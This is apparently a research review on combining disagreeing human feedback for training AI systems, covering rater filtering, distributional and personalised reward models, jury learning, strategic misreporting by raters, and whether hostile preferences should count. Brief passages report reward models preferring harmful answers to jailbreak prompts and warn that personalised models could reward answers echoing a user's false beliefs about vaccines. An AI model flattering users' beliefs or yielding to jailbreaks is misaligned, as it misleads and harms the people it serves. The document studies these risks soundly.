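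The amount of data may also matter. Keeping every rating gives about three labels per answer, while voting and averaging each give one. Quantity therefore can't easily explain why averaging beat voting, but it could explain the poor result from keeping only answers with full agreement. Raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, so only about 260 would have been left to train on. Ali and colleagues used equal amounts of data to compare groups of raters, but they don't report the sizes of these five training sets.

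Dropping neutral ratings and reducing the rest to "agree" or "disagree" also shrank the improvement in toxicity, from 0.242 to 0.198. On a test of general knowledge, the effects varied from model to model. The largest model gained 2.5 points when trained on every rating and lost 3.6 with majority voting, but another did slightly better with voting. All seven were "uncensored" models with few safeguards, so the same choices might matter less in a model that already avoids toxic language.

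### Hateful or merely offensive?

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied disputed cases in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed about nearly half of the posts used for training. In the test data, 43% of the disputes were only about whether a post was hateful or offensive.

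The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a small language model, to classify the posts. The first learned from the majority label. The second learned from each label's share of the votes, so a post with two votes for "hateful" and one for "offensive" counted as two-thirds hateful. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged those outputs to make its prediction.

| | Majority label | Shares of votes | Separate raters |
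|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the majority on unanimous posts | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Matched the majority on disputed posts | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Matched a minority rater on disputed posts | 29% | 31% | 31% |
| Average confidence when wrong about a hateful-or-offensive dispute | 71% | 65% | 50% |

Muhumuza and colleagues write that about 70% of the models' predictions on disputed posts matched the majority. That figure seems to include every prediction that didn't match a minority rater, even when the model chose a label that no rater had given. The share that actually matched the majority was 55–58%, according to the second row of the table.

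All three models sided with the majority about twice as often as with the minority. When three raters split two to one, the majority also has twice as many members, so the models roughly reproduced the balance of opinion among the raters. Changing the training labels hardly affected this. This is weak support for the claim in the paper's title. But each post still gets a single label, so raters who disagree with that label have no influence on how a moderation system treats the post.

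The effect on confidence is clearer. When people disagreed over whether a post was hateful or offensive and the model contradicted the majority, the model trained on majority labels was 71% confident on average, compared with 65% for the model trained on vote shares. The third model's confidence was lower still, but averaging 106 outputs would tend to lower it anyway. If a platform sends only uncertain cases to human moderators, an overconfident model will send them fewer of the posts people disagree about.

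The dataset also contains evidence about whether the dissenting raters were careless. Raters highlighted the words that justified their label, and the researchers measured the overlap between two raters' highlights by dividing the number of words both marked by the number either marked. In disputes between "hateful" and "offensive", this overlap averaged 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels.

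Someone who hadn't read the post would be unlikely to mark the same words as a careful rater, so the matching highlights are evidence against careless reading. They don't show that the raters had different values. Many hateful posts contain an obvious slur, and a rater could highlight it but still hesitate between the two labels or misunderstand where the instructions drew the line.

With only three raters per post, the researchers couldn't rule out that a lone dissenter had made a mistake. They also had no information about who the raters were, so they couldn't test whether people from the groups the posts attacked judged them differently. Because "offensive" lies between the other two labels, we would expect raters to disagree about it more often even if they all had the same values.

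### Losses that appear only in labels and surveys

Ali and colleagues and Muhumuza and colleagues measured toxicity and misplaced confidence in trained models. The evidence for other losses comes only from what people said they wanted or would accept, so we can only infer how those losses affect a model. We also have to infer the effect of the filter that Ghafouri and colleagues applied to inconsistent raters, because they found that it changed harm labels but didn't test it by training a model.

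*Hidden Consensus* studies how pooling feedback can make reasonable interpretations disappear. The study is set in Malaysia because people there often answer the same question from different historical, religious or regional perspectives. For example, some might date the country's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A system that has to settle on one date will lose the other interpretation.

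Twenty Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts based on local online discussions. Each prompt had three answers, and three people marked each answer as acceptable or not. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers each had the support of two or more people. For those prompts, choosing only the most popular answer would discard another that most of its raters accepted.

In three of the four examples the researchers describe, the answer that would survive gives practical advice, while a discarded one explains more of the cultural or moral background. When a prompt asked about a village proverb that somebody might take as an insult, a discarded answer explained that the proverb was a gentle invitation to take part in local culture. When another asked about using Malay in a private company, the discarded answer discussed the tension between national identity and business custom.

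The written reasons are better evidence than the 79% figure that people saw merit in several answers. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted 65% at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. However, the researchers selected only a few of the written reasons to describe.

The discarded answers also had majority support, so the study is not mainly about dissent. On 41% of prompts, two or more answers tied for most popular, and the winner depended on how the researchers broke the tie. A reward model could give tied answers equal scores, so any loss would come from later training, which the study didn't test.

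In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) studied a wider range of people. They used the PRISM dataset, for which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries. Participants wrote a few sentences telling an AI model how to behave, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted the values participants mentioned into categories.

Truthfulness was the most common request, but only 49% of people mentioned it, and no other value reached 25%. People also meant different things by it. Some wanted sources or expert consensus, while others wanted every side of an issue, or facts that were unpopular or politically incorrect. In one conversation in the dataset, a user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed accurate answers as propaganda. That user and someone who wants expert consensus could both ask for the truth and then reward opposite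 answers.

On other questions, people openly wanted opposite things. About 15% of participants brought up whether AI should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't, and the rest were undecided or mixed. Guardrails, such as refusals and warnings, came up in 11% of responses; 65% of these were in favour and 23% against. One critic described a chatbot that refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent.

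Some preferences differed by demographic group. Men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than women to ask for friendliness and support, and people with a graduate degree were about 11 points more likely than others to ask for truthfulness. People from Nordic countries were 19 points more likely to ask for customisation. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale tested many combinations without hypotheses set in advance, so they treat these results as leads for further research.

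The survey shows the variety of people's wishes better than it measures how common each one is. All the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. The two human coders agreed only moderately about which values a response expressed.

Many people also attached conditions to their wishes. One wrote that AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". A choice between a chatty answer and a formal one can't record that condition. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that a single reward model is unlikely to preserve such wishes. But a model that follows instructions can be formal by default and chatty on request, so measuring the loss would require testing a trained model on prompts that ask for a chatty tone and prompts that don't.

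People's choices may not reflect their stated values. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 answers that contained factual claims. Nine of those answers had errors, and in two cases the user had preferred the option with the most mistakes. Keeping every comparison wouldn't solve this, because these users chose less accurate answers even though many participants had asked for accuracy.

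### When filtering improves a model

Other experiments support removing some labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets, which included labels from people and from language models. In the most successful method, six publicly available reward models scored every pair of answers. If more than half gave a higher score to the answer originally labeled as worse, Yeh and Li removed the pair. They also tried reversing the label.

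They trained a language model on each version of the data and had a separate reward model score its answers. Higher scores are better.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Disputed pairs removed | Disputed labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.0 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.3 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 5.5 |

Removing the flagged pairs improved the score on all four datasets, while reversing their labels made it worse on three. Yeh and Li looked at 50 of the pairs that the method had flagged in HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts. Some prompts were only greetings, and others asked for product descriptions without naming the products. When both answers to such a prompt are bad, reversing the label teaches the model to prefer the other bad answer.

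The filter therefore seems to have removed some material that contained little information about anyone's values. But with a different training algorithm, the filter lowered the score on HelpSteer2 from 6.9 to 4.3. Several of the other cleaning methods made results worse even with the original algorithm.

These scores also can't show whether the filter harmed a minority. Reward models trained on similar data may share the same biases. If they all give blunt answers low scores, the six that choose which pairs to remove will remove those where someone preferred the blunt answer, and the one that scores the result will rate it highly. GPT-4o mostly rated answers from the models trained on the filtered data as better, but it may share those biases too.

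*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a related filter that keeps labels when reward models agree with them and reverses the others. One test used two earlier reward models as filters and had people check the results. People agreed with about 70% of the kept labels and about 60% of the reversals. By that standard, up to four in ten reversals replaced a label that people would have accepted.

Filtering is easier to do safely when it targets inattention. *Users as Annotators* (2025) simulated users who differed in how carefully they judged answers. Removing the 20% who seemed least attentive raised the trained model's average score by more than 10%. But attentive users in this simulation all followed the same reward model, so there were no sincere dissenters for the filter to remove by mistake.

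Results with real raters are less impressive. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) reports a test on MultiPref, where raters had recorded how confident they were. Filtering by confidence slightly improved the model's scores on two measures and slightly lowered its score on a third. This kind of filter doesn't exclude judgments for disagreeing with others, but it favours raters who feel confident.

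Training data with little disagreement may even help a model learn how groups differ. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) examines models that predict how a particular person will judge a possibly hateful comment. Telling a model about the rater's background helped most when the training data contained little disagreement and the test data contained a lot. The paper suggests that clearer examples make the patterns easier to learn. Shuffling the background information among raters made predictions worse, so the models were using real links between people's backgrounds and their judgments.

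A developer who finds no loss after filtering may also be using a test that can't detect one. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions*, corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels was enough to halve the strength of the reward signal, but the reward model's accuracy on ordinary test pairs barely changed. When half the labels were corrupt, choosing the answers the reward model scored highest was no better than choosing at random, even though the answers seemed to improve steadily when measured by its scores.

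Average scores can also hide a loss. Suppose a filter makes a model's answers one point better for 90% of users and five points worse for the other 10%. The average still rises by 0.4 points. To detect the loss, researchers would have to ask the people whose labels they removed to do a blind comparison of the models trained with and without the filter. Neither Yeh and Li nor Ali and colleagues did this, so their experiments can't show whether a change made a model worse for a minority.

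## Which learning methods keep disagreement, and what do they cost?

Keeping every label doesn't by itself protect a minority, because the usual training method still merges the labels into one score per answer. Other methods use the same feedback differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the stakes with an imaginary chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students, but a few can't work out how to afford college without it.

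Suppose ten students compare three answers. X leaves the grant out, Z mentions it in a sentence, and Y explains it in full. The values below are invented.

| | X | Z | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to each of seven richer students | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Value to each of three poorer students | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Average share of comparisons won (Borda count) | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Average value | 0.7 | 2.36 | 3.0 |
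| Value to the worse-off group | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Pooled comparisons rank X first. Y has the highest average value, although seven students get nothing from it. X and Y each leave one group with nothing, so Z is best for the worse-off group. All three rules are applied to the same ten people, so a developer has to choose between them on grounds of fairness.

### Why pooled comparisons favour X

The seven rank X first, Z second and Y third, and the three rank them in the reverse order. X therefore wins 70% of its comparisons with either rival. Z wins 30% against X and 70% against Y, for an average of 50%, and Y wins 30% against either.

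The Bradley–Terry model follows these averages because training raises an answer's score when it wins more often than the score predicts and lowers it when it wins less often. The adjustments stop when each answer's predicted share of wins, averaged over its rivals, equals its observed share. Here the scores settle about 0.58 apart, so the formula predicts that X beats Z 64% of the time and Y 76% of the time. Both figures are wrong, but their average matches X's observed share of 70%. Since a higher score means a higher predicted chance against every rival, ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

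The labels would be the same if the three poorer students valued Z at 0.2 and Y at 0.3, but X would then have the highest average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

### What hesitation reveals

So far, everyone has picked the answer they prefer, however small the difference. Real people waver when two options are nearly equal to them. If each student follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own values, the comparisons look like this:

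| | The seven | The three | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose X over Z | 55% | 0% | 39% |
| Choose X over Y | 73% | 0% | 51% |
| Choose Z over Y | 69% | 2% | 49% |

Z now has the highest Borda count, at 55%, and X has the lowest, at 45%. The seven students waver because little is at stake for them, so a filter that removed inconsistent raters would discard the evidence that moved X from first place to last. The method works only if people waver because they have little at stake, and not because they are tired or distracted.

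Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how far such evidence can help. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average value any model could have achieved to the average value the trained model achieves. People's values run from 0 to 1, and β measures how decisively they choose between options. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. RLHF's distortion is at least about β, and it can grow exponentially with β when training must keep the model close to its earlier version.

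A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee of about β/2. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in pooled comparisons, rather than giving each answer a score. In our example, Z beats X, X beats Y and Y beats Z, so every answer loses to another. The method would give Y 83% of the time, Z 9% and X 8%, for an average value of about 2.75, close to the maximum of 3.0. But two of the three comparisons are almost tied, so slightly different values could produce a very different mix. The guarantee also covers only the average, and here the seven students would usually get the answer that is worth nothing to them.

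### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores. One version predicts an average and a spread, and another assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores. Training maximises the probability that a score drawn from the preferred answer's range is higher than one drawn from the rejected answer's. An answer that some raters love and others hate should get a wide range.

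They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The models had no data on which instruction a rater had followed. In the version with averages and spreads, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data. It explained only 53% when the researchers combined the two, a drop that showed information was missing.

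They then tried jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts. The version with fixed scores did worse at first, at 32%. When the researchers ranked answers by the bottom of their predicted range instead, the figure fell to 13%. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed at 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. The improvement therefore came from caution about disputed answers, which predicting a range made possible.

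The same caution can harm a minority. If a model learned the students' values exactly, ranking answers by their lowest score would select Z and reject Y, the answer that matters most to the poorer students.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a similar design that improved accuracy by 2.9–7.4% over earlier reward models. The paper treats a wide range as a sign of both model uncertainty and disagreement among raters, so it doesn't solve the problem of telling them apart. Its benchmarks mainly test whether a model picks the answer marked as better, so the accuracy gain is weak evidence that the model represents dissent.

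Developers who have only one label per pair can try to estimate how much people would disagree. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) had a language model judge each training pair ten times, because asking more people would have cost too much. They trained a reward model to separate the scores of the two responses by an extra margin of 1 if the ten judgments were unanimous, 0.4 if they split 7–3, and 0 if they split evenly.

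This helped on prompts with several good answers, where the correlation between the reward model's predictions and human estimates of how ten people would vote rose from 0.57 to 0.63. The correlation barely changed on prompts with one right answer. But only three people supplied those estimates. Ten judgments from one language model may also leave out the minority views a developer is trying to keep.

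### Choosing a jury

A range of scores shows that people disagree but doesn't identify who holds which view. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by predicting how each rater would judge a new comment. It uses 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. The model combines the comment's text with what it has learned about each rater and the groups that rater belongs to, much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will like. Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings.

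A moderator then chooses the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men. The software draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with 100 juries of the same make-up and uses the median result. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

| What the model knew | Average error in predicting one person's rating |
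|---|---|
| The comment only | 0.90 |
| The comment and the rater's groups | 0.81 |
| The comment, the rater's groups and the individual rater | 0.61 |

Most of the improvement came from knowing who the individual rater was, so jury seats labelled by race, gender or politics are a crude way to represent views, though they can correct a serious imbalance. The standard model's error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, and jury learning reduced these to 0.65 and 0.62.

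Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of them. On average, these juries changed 14% of a standard classifier's decisions about whether a comment was toxic, mostly on comments that divided raters. This doesn't show that the new decisions were better. The standard classifier also had a different design, so some decisions may have changed because of the model rather than who was on the jury.

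Someone still has to choose the jurors, and Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist classifier. They also warn that a company could use a jury to avoid responsibility for its own decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's make-up so that the people it affects can challenge it.

### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes raising the score of whichever group is doing worst, which would select Z in our example. The method sorts raters into groups by their choices alone. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

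The language model trains in rounds. Each round, the software finds the group whose reward model scores the current answers lowest, then adjusts the language model to raise that score. The usual penalty keeps the language model close to its earlier version.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on two groups of simulated users with different tastes. An ordinary reward model correctly predicted 70% of the second group's choices when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% when the first group was ten times larger. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's.

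| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups of equal size | 56% | 52% |
| One reward model, first group ten times larger | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 58% | 60% |

The second group gained and the first lost nothing. But the researchers appear to have trained the MaxMin version on groups of equal size, so the top row is the fairest comparison. In that row, the second group gained 8 points instead of 15. The test had only 50 prompts, and the researchers set the number of groups to two in advance.

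There is no correct number of groups to sort real raters into. If a developer chooses two, people with quite different views may end up in the same group. If the developer chooses twenty, a handful of eccentric raters could become the worst-off group and shift the model toward their preferences, making it worse for everyone else.

Finding the worst-off group also means comparing scores across groups, and Bradley–Terry scores don't support this. Only the gaps between scores affect the model's predictions, so adding five points to every score in one group's reward model would leave its predictions unchanged but could make a different group look worst off. A developer has to decide what counts as zero for each group, and preference comparisons contain no information about that.

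### A model for each person

If the chatbot could tell the students apart, it could give X to the seven and Y to the three. The average value would be 3.7, higher than any single answer could achieve, and nobody would lose. This is the attraction of a personalised reward model, which predicts what each user will prefer.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. Training a separate reward model for each person worked well when there was plenty of data. A shared model that also learned about each user did up to 6% better, because it could use data from similar people.

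Borrowing from similar people helps a user less when there are few of them. One simulated user agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. A standard reward model failed to capture this user's preferences, a separate model succeeded, and the shared model succeeded only partly. *PAFO* (2026) found that the fewer people in the training data shared a user's preferences, the less accurately personalised models predicted them, both on the dataset this simulated user came from and on a second benchmark.

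New users are another difficulty. The best method for them needed 30 to 300 comparisons from each person to come close to a model trained on that person's full data. Few people will make even 30 before they start using a chatbot.

The evidence that personalisation helps real people is thinner. Dong and colleagues found the largest gains in two datasets of artificial preferences. Most methods did about equally well on the third, which contained real judgments of summaries by five people, each of whom agreed with the majority 81–87% of the time. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that reward models' scores for personalised answers correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings. Trained human raters also agreed only moderately, so part of the problem may be that outsiders can't easily judge what suits somebody else. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses pairs of answers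 that are equally good in general but differ in how well they fit one user's needs, and leading reward models struggle to pick the better fit.

Personalisation can also weaken a model's other abilities. On the two artificial datasets, Dong and colleagues found that tuning a reward model to individuals lowered its scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. They also warn that personalised systems could reinforce users' existing views. In the survey described earlier, one user dismissed accurate answers about vaccines as propaganda. A reward model that learned this user's preferences perfectly would score answers higher when they agreed with the user's view of vaccines.

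Keeping disagreement also requires records of who disagreed. Gordon and colleagues point out that a diverse jury may require data on private traits such as sexual orientation, and that an attacker might be able to recover this data. Removing names gives limited protection, since a distinctive pattern of answers can identify someone.

### Asking how much it matters

When everyone has to share one answer, personalisation can't replace information about how strongly people feel. A developer might look for that information in angry messages, but anger also depends on people's bargaining power. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked for this information directly in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*.

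Comparisons alone provably can't always identify the model someone prefers. For example, one model might avoid a dangerous medical error while another writes more elegantly. Two developers agree that the first gives the better medical answer and the second the better letter, but one cares more about medicine and the other about letters. Their comparisons are identical, so no training method using only these comparisons can give both developers the model they want.

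For more than 25,000 pairs of answers, Whitfill and Slocum then asked raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. This took about 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. Raters offered a lot to replace an error message with a real answer, and very little to replace a chatty definition of "nuclear family" with a more formal one.

In one test, two models differed on only three prompts, so raters could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts raters stated favoured the model the rater preferred in 90% of 401 cases, while training on ordinary comparisons did so in 83%. In a more realistic test, the two methods chose the preferred answer about equally often. Training on amounts did better when the researchers gave more weight to pairs that raters had valued highly (57% against 53%), but worse on questions of style (56% against 67%).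 Training on amounts therefore shifted the model's mistakes towards cases that mattered less to raters.

Their theory concerns one developer's priorities. Using such amounts to settle conflicts between people is harder, because a rich person may offer more than a poor one for the same benefit. Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each rater's amounts by that rater's own standard deviation, which puts everyone on a similar scale. In our example, Z would then win instead of Y. This scaling would stop someone from gaining influence by multiplying every amount by ten, but it would also hide that the three poorer students have more at stake.

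### When raters exaggerate

Without such rescaling, people can get the answer they prefer by lying about how much they value it. Suppose the system chooses the answer with the highest average value. If just three of the seven richer students claim to value X at 10, X's average rises from 0.7 to 3.4 and it beats Y. People lose nothing by exaggerating like this, because they only have to state an amount.

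People can still gain by misreporting their preferences when only comparisons are collected. The seven students who wavered could put X back in first place by pretending to be certain and always choosing it. People can also lie about their order of preference. Suppose six students favour X and four favour Y. Honest comparisons give X a Borda count of 60%, Z 50% and Y 40%. If the four pretend to like Z best, Z wins every comparison with Y and 40% of those with X. This raises Z's Borda count to 70% and puts it first, so the four get an answer they value at 6 instead of one they value at 0.

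Raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences once they understand how a developer combines their labels (*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, 2026). In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that two existing methods, MaxMin-RLHF and one other, reward some raters for misreporting. With the other method, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, that rater disagrees with everyone else and gains influence by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

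A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k raters, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the average value that the best possible model would, or a tenth with ten raters. The reason is that, by a classic voting theorem, a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options, and both can turn out badly for almost everyone.

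Using medians partly protects against raters who lie about their preferences. The method fits a separate reward model to each rater, then takes the median weight that raters give to each feature of an answer. Suppose five raters give brevity weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the last one claims 100 instead, the average rises from 3 to 22, but the median stays at 3. The method also allows for uncertainty by choosing the model that does best under pessimistic estimates. A rater can still gain slightly by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as each rater supplies more data.

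This result requires that a model can adjust every feature independently, which often isn't possible in real answers, since making an answer shorter usually removes detail. The median also leaves out sincere strong feeling, because it limits exaggeration by not counting how far people are from the middle. In our example, the medians are 1 for X, 0.8 for Z and 0 for Y, and X wins again.

Other researchers try to reward raters for honesty. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes changing raters' weights as they work, so that honest raters earn more influence or money over time. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a related scheme that tries to find the most accurate rater, which makes little sense when people want different things.

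*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also discusses ways to pay people for answering questions that have no answer key. In one, the Bayesian truth serum, people give their own answer and guess what others will say, and they earn more if their answer proves more common than people guessed. This can reward someone for admitting to an unusual view. But a few cents is unlikely to stop people from answering dishonestly if they care deeply about how the finished system behaves.

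*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that the extra room for manipulation created by randomness in raters' choices is small if they would choose decisively on every question the finished system will face. All of these results are proofs about what raters could do, and they don't measure how often raters do it. Contractors who never see how a developer uses their labels have little reason to lie, but members of a campaign group have much more when they rate a public chatbot's answers about their cause.

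### When one answer has to serve everyone

Some decisions can't be personalised. A platform can either leave a comment up or remove it, and the two flatmates who want 17 and 21 degrees share one thermostat. Jury learning or separate reward models could predict how each flatmate would react to every setting. If each degree away from their preferred temperature bothers them equally, the average and the worst-off rule both allow a compromise at 19 degrees. If the one who wants 21 is ill and suffers much more from each degree below that, both rules move the setting upwards, which gives the other flatmate a reason to claim to be ill too.

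Better predictions would show how much each flatmate dislikes the other's preferred temperature, but not whether the system should reduce total discomfort or protect whoever suffers most. The developer has to make that choice or leave it to the flatmates.

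## Should sincere hostile wishes count?

The flatmates want different temperatures, but neither wants the other to be cold. Some people, however, do want others to suffer. Even if a developer rules out carelessness, trolling and misunderstanding, and correctly infers someone's motive, they still have to decide whether such a wish deserves any weight.

Suppose Ruth lost her savings to a financial adviser who lied to her. She won't get the money back, but she wants him to go to prison. Carl dislikes the immigrants in his town and wants them to be poorer, though he would gain nothing from it. Both are sincere, and both want somebody else to be worse off. Many people would sympathise with Ruth and not with Carl, but it is hard to find a principle that separates them.

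### If every wish counts

The computer scientist Stuart Russell offers a simple model of hostile wishes in *Human Compatible* (2019). Alice's overall utility is her own well-being plus a "caring factor" times Bob's well-being. The factor is positive if she is happier when Bob does well, zero if she is selfish, and negative if she is happier when he does badly, even if she gains nothing else from it. A system that serves everybody tries to maximise the sum of their overall utilities.

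In such a sum, mild dislike shared by many people can outweigh a person's own well-being. Suppose ten townspeople each have a caring factor of −0.2 towards one immigrant. Her well-being has a weight of 1 in her own utility and a combined −2 in theirs, so its total weight is −1. The system would then make her poorer even if nobody else got the money. If only Carl disliked her, the total weight would be 0.8, and the system would help her but give her lower priority than other people.

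### Harsanyi's exclusion

The economist John Harsanyi wanted to base morality on people's preferences without reaching results like this. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), he argued that what is good for a person ultimately depends on that person's own wants. But before adding those wants up, he replaced people's "manifest" preferences with their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in the best state of mind for making a choice. If Carl wants immigrants to be poorer only because he wrongly believes that they get free houses, this step removes his wish.

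Harsanyi then removed clearly antisocial wishes, such as those arising from "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He thought our obligations to other people rest on goodwill. Goodwill towards Carl can't oblige us to help him hurt a third person out of malice. Carl's other wishes, such as for a warm house or a good doctor, still count as much as anyone's.

This argument is persuasive if morality rests on goodwill. Someone who thinks morality also includes giving people what they deserve can reply that Ruth has a claim on us that doesn't depend on our sympathy for her. Harsanyi's list is also a problem for her because it includes resentment, which can be a fitting response to a wrong.

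Harsanyi's theory could still support sending the adviser to prison. He judged moral rules by what would happen if everybody knew and followed them, and a rule that swindlers go to prison may protect other people's savings. But Ruth's wish would not count in that decision, so if prison deterred nobody and protected nobody, she would have no reason under the theory to expect it.

Harsanyi knew he needed a better way to decide which wishes to exclude. In a note, he discussed the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who had distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests without giving a clear test. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory theory of the difference would be a major advance, but he left the task for another occasion.

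### Why envy and pride are harder

Russell accepts Harsanyi's argument about malice and suggests that designers put a cautious "thumb on the scales" against it. He is less sure about envy and pride, which he considers much more common. He repeats a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and a child in a flood. The farmer said he was quite happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

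An envious person suffers from the gap between someone else's well-being and their own, and a proud person enjoys being ahead. Either can gain from the other person's loss, as a sadist can. But if a system tries to ignore envy, it first has to separate it from caring. Suppose Alice has a caring factor of 0.5 towards Bob, but also loses 0.25 for every point by which he is ahead of her:

Alice's utility = A + 0.5B − 0.25(B − A) = 1.25 × (A + 0.2B)

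Here A and B are Alice's and Bob's well-being. Multiplying all of someone's utilities by 1.25 doesn't change their choices, so Alice behaves like a woman with a caring factor of 0.2 and no envy. If the system ignores envy, it should use a caring factor of 0.5 for Alice and 0.2 for the other woman, but it can't tell from their choices which is which.

Russell also warns that pride and envy may be essential to self-esteem, especially in their positive forms, self-respect and admiration. And people can mistake a complaint about fairness for envy. A nurse who wants her manager to lose his bonus may be envious, or she may think he took it from her ward's budget.

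Russell adds that a system can learn about cruel people's preferences without becoming cruel, because its goal is to satisfy preferences, not to imitate behaviour. A reader of the book replied in a forum post, *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, that this doesn't explain what the system should do with the cruel preferences. Russell's later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists "the preferences of evil individuals" among the open research problems.

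His reassurance also applies less well to RLHF, which directly increases the likelihood of answers people prefer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* proposes filtering out human feedback that could make a system spiteful. That risk would be a reason to discard some of Carl's feedback even if nobody ever acted on his wish about immigrants.

### Wishes about other people's lives

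A developer could sort wishes by whose life they concern instead of by whether they are hostile. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin took this approach in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). According to a summary by BLTC Research, he distinguished preferences about what we ourselves do or get (personal) from preferences about what other people do or get (external). He argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting. Carl's wish to be rich should count, and so should an immigrant's. If Carl's wish for the immigrant to be poor counts as well, he has a say over her share in addition to his own.

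Kind wishes cause double counting too. The table shows how much weight a system using Russell's model would give to the well-being of three people. Ten townspeople each have a caring factor of −0.2 towards the first and 0.2 towards the second, and nobody has any feelings about the third.

| | Every wish counts | Hostile wishes removed | All external wishes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disliked immigrant | −1 | 1 | 1 |
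| Popular resident | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Stranger | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing only the hostile wishes protects the immigrant from deliberate harm, but the popular resident still counts three times as much as she does. Only Dworkin's wider exclusion makes them equal. Harsanyi later accepted it in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, written in the early 1990s, where he said that social utility should leave out all external preferences.

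A drawback is that this also excludes kind external wishes, such as a father's wish for his daughter to recover from an illness. Often that matters little, because her own wish to recover still counts. It matters more if she is a baby and can't tell anyone what she wants.

The rule also treats Ruth and Carl alike, since both have wishes about what happens to someone else. Either could try to get around the rule by rewording the wish to seem to be about their own life. Ruth could say she wants to live where people can't cheat her and get away with it, and Carl could say he wants to live in a town where people like him rank highest. Somebody then has to decide which wording to accept.

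Dworkin knew that people don't separate the two kinds of preference when they vote. He therefore saw individual rights as a way to forbid decisions that probably depended on external preferences. A right to equal treatment would stop the town from imposing a special tax on immigrants, however many people voted for it.

### Laundering preferences

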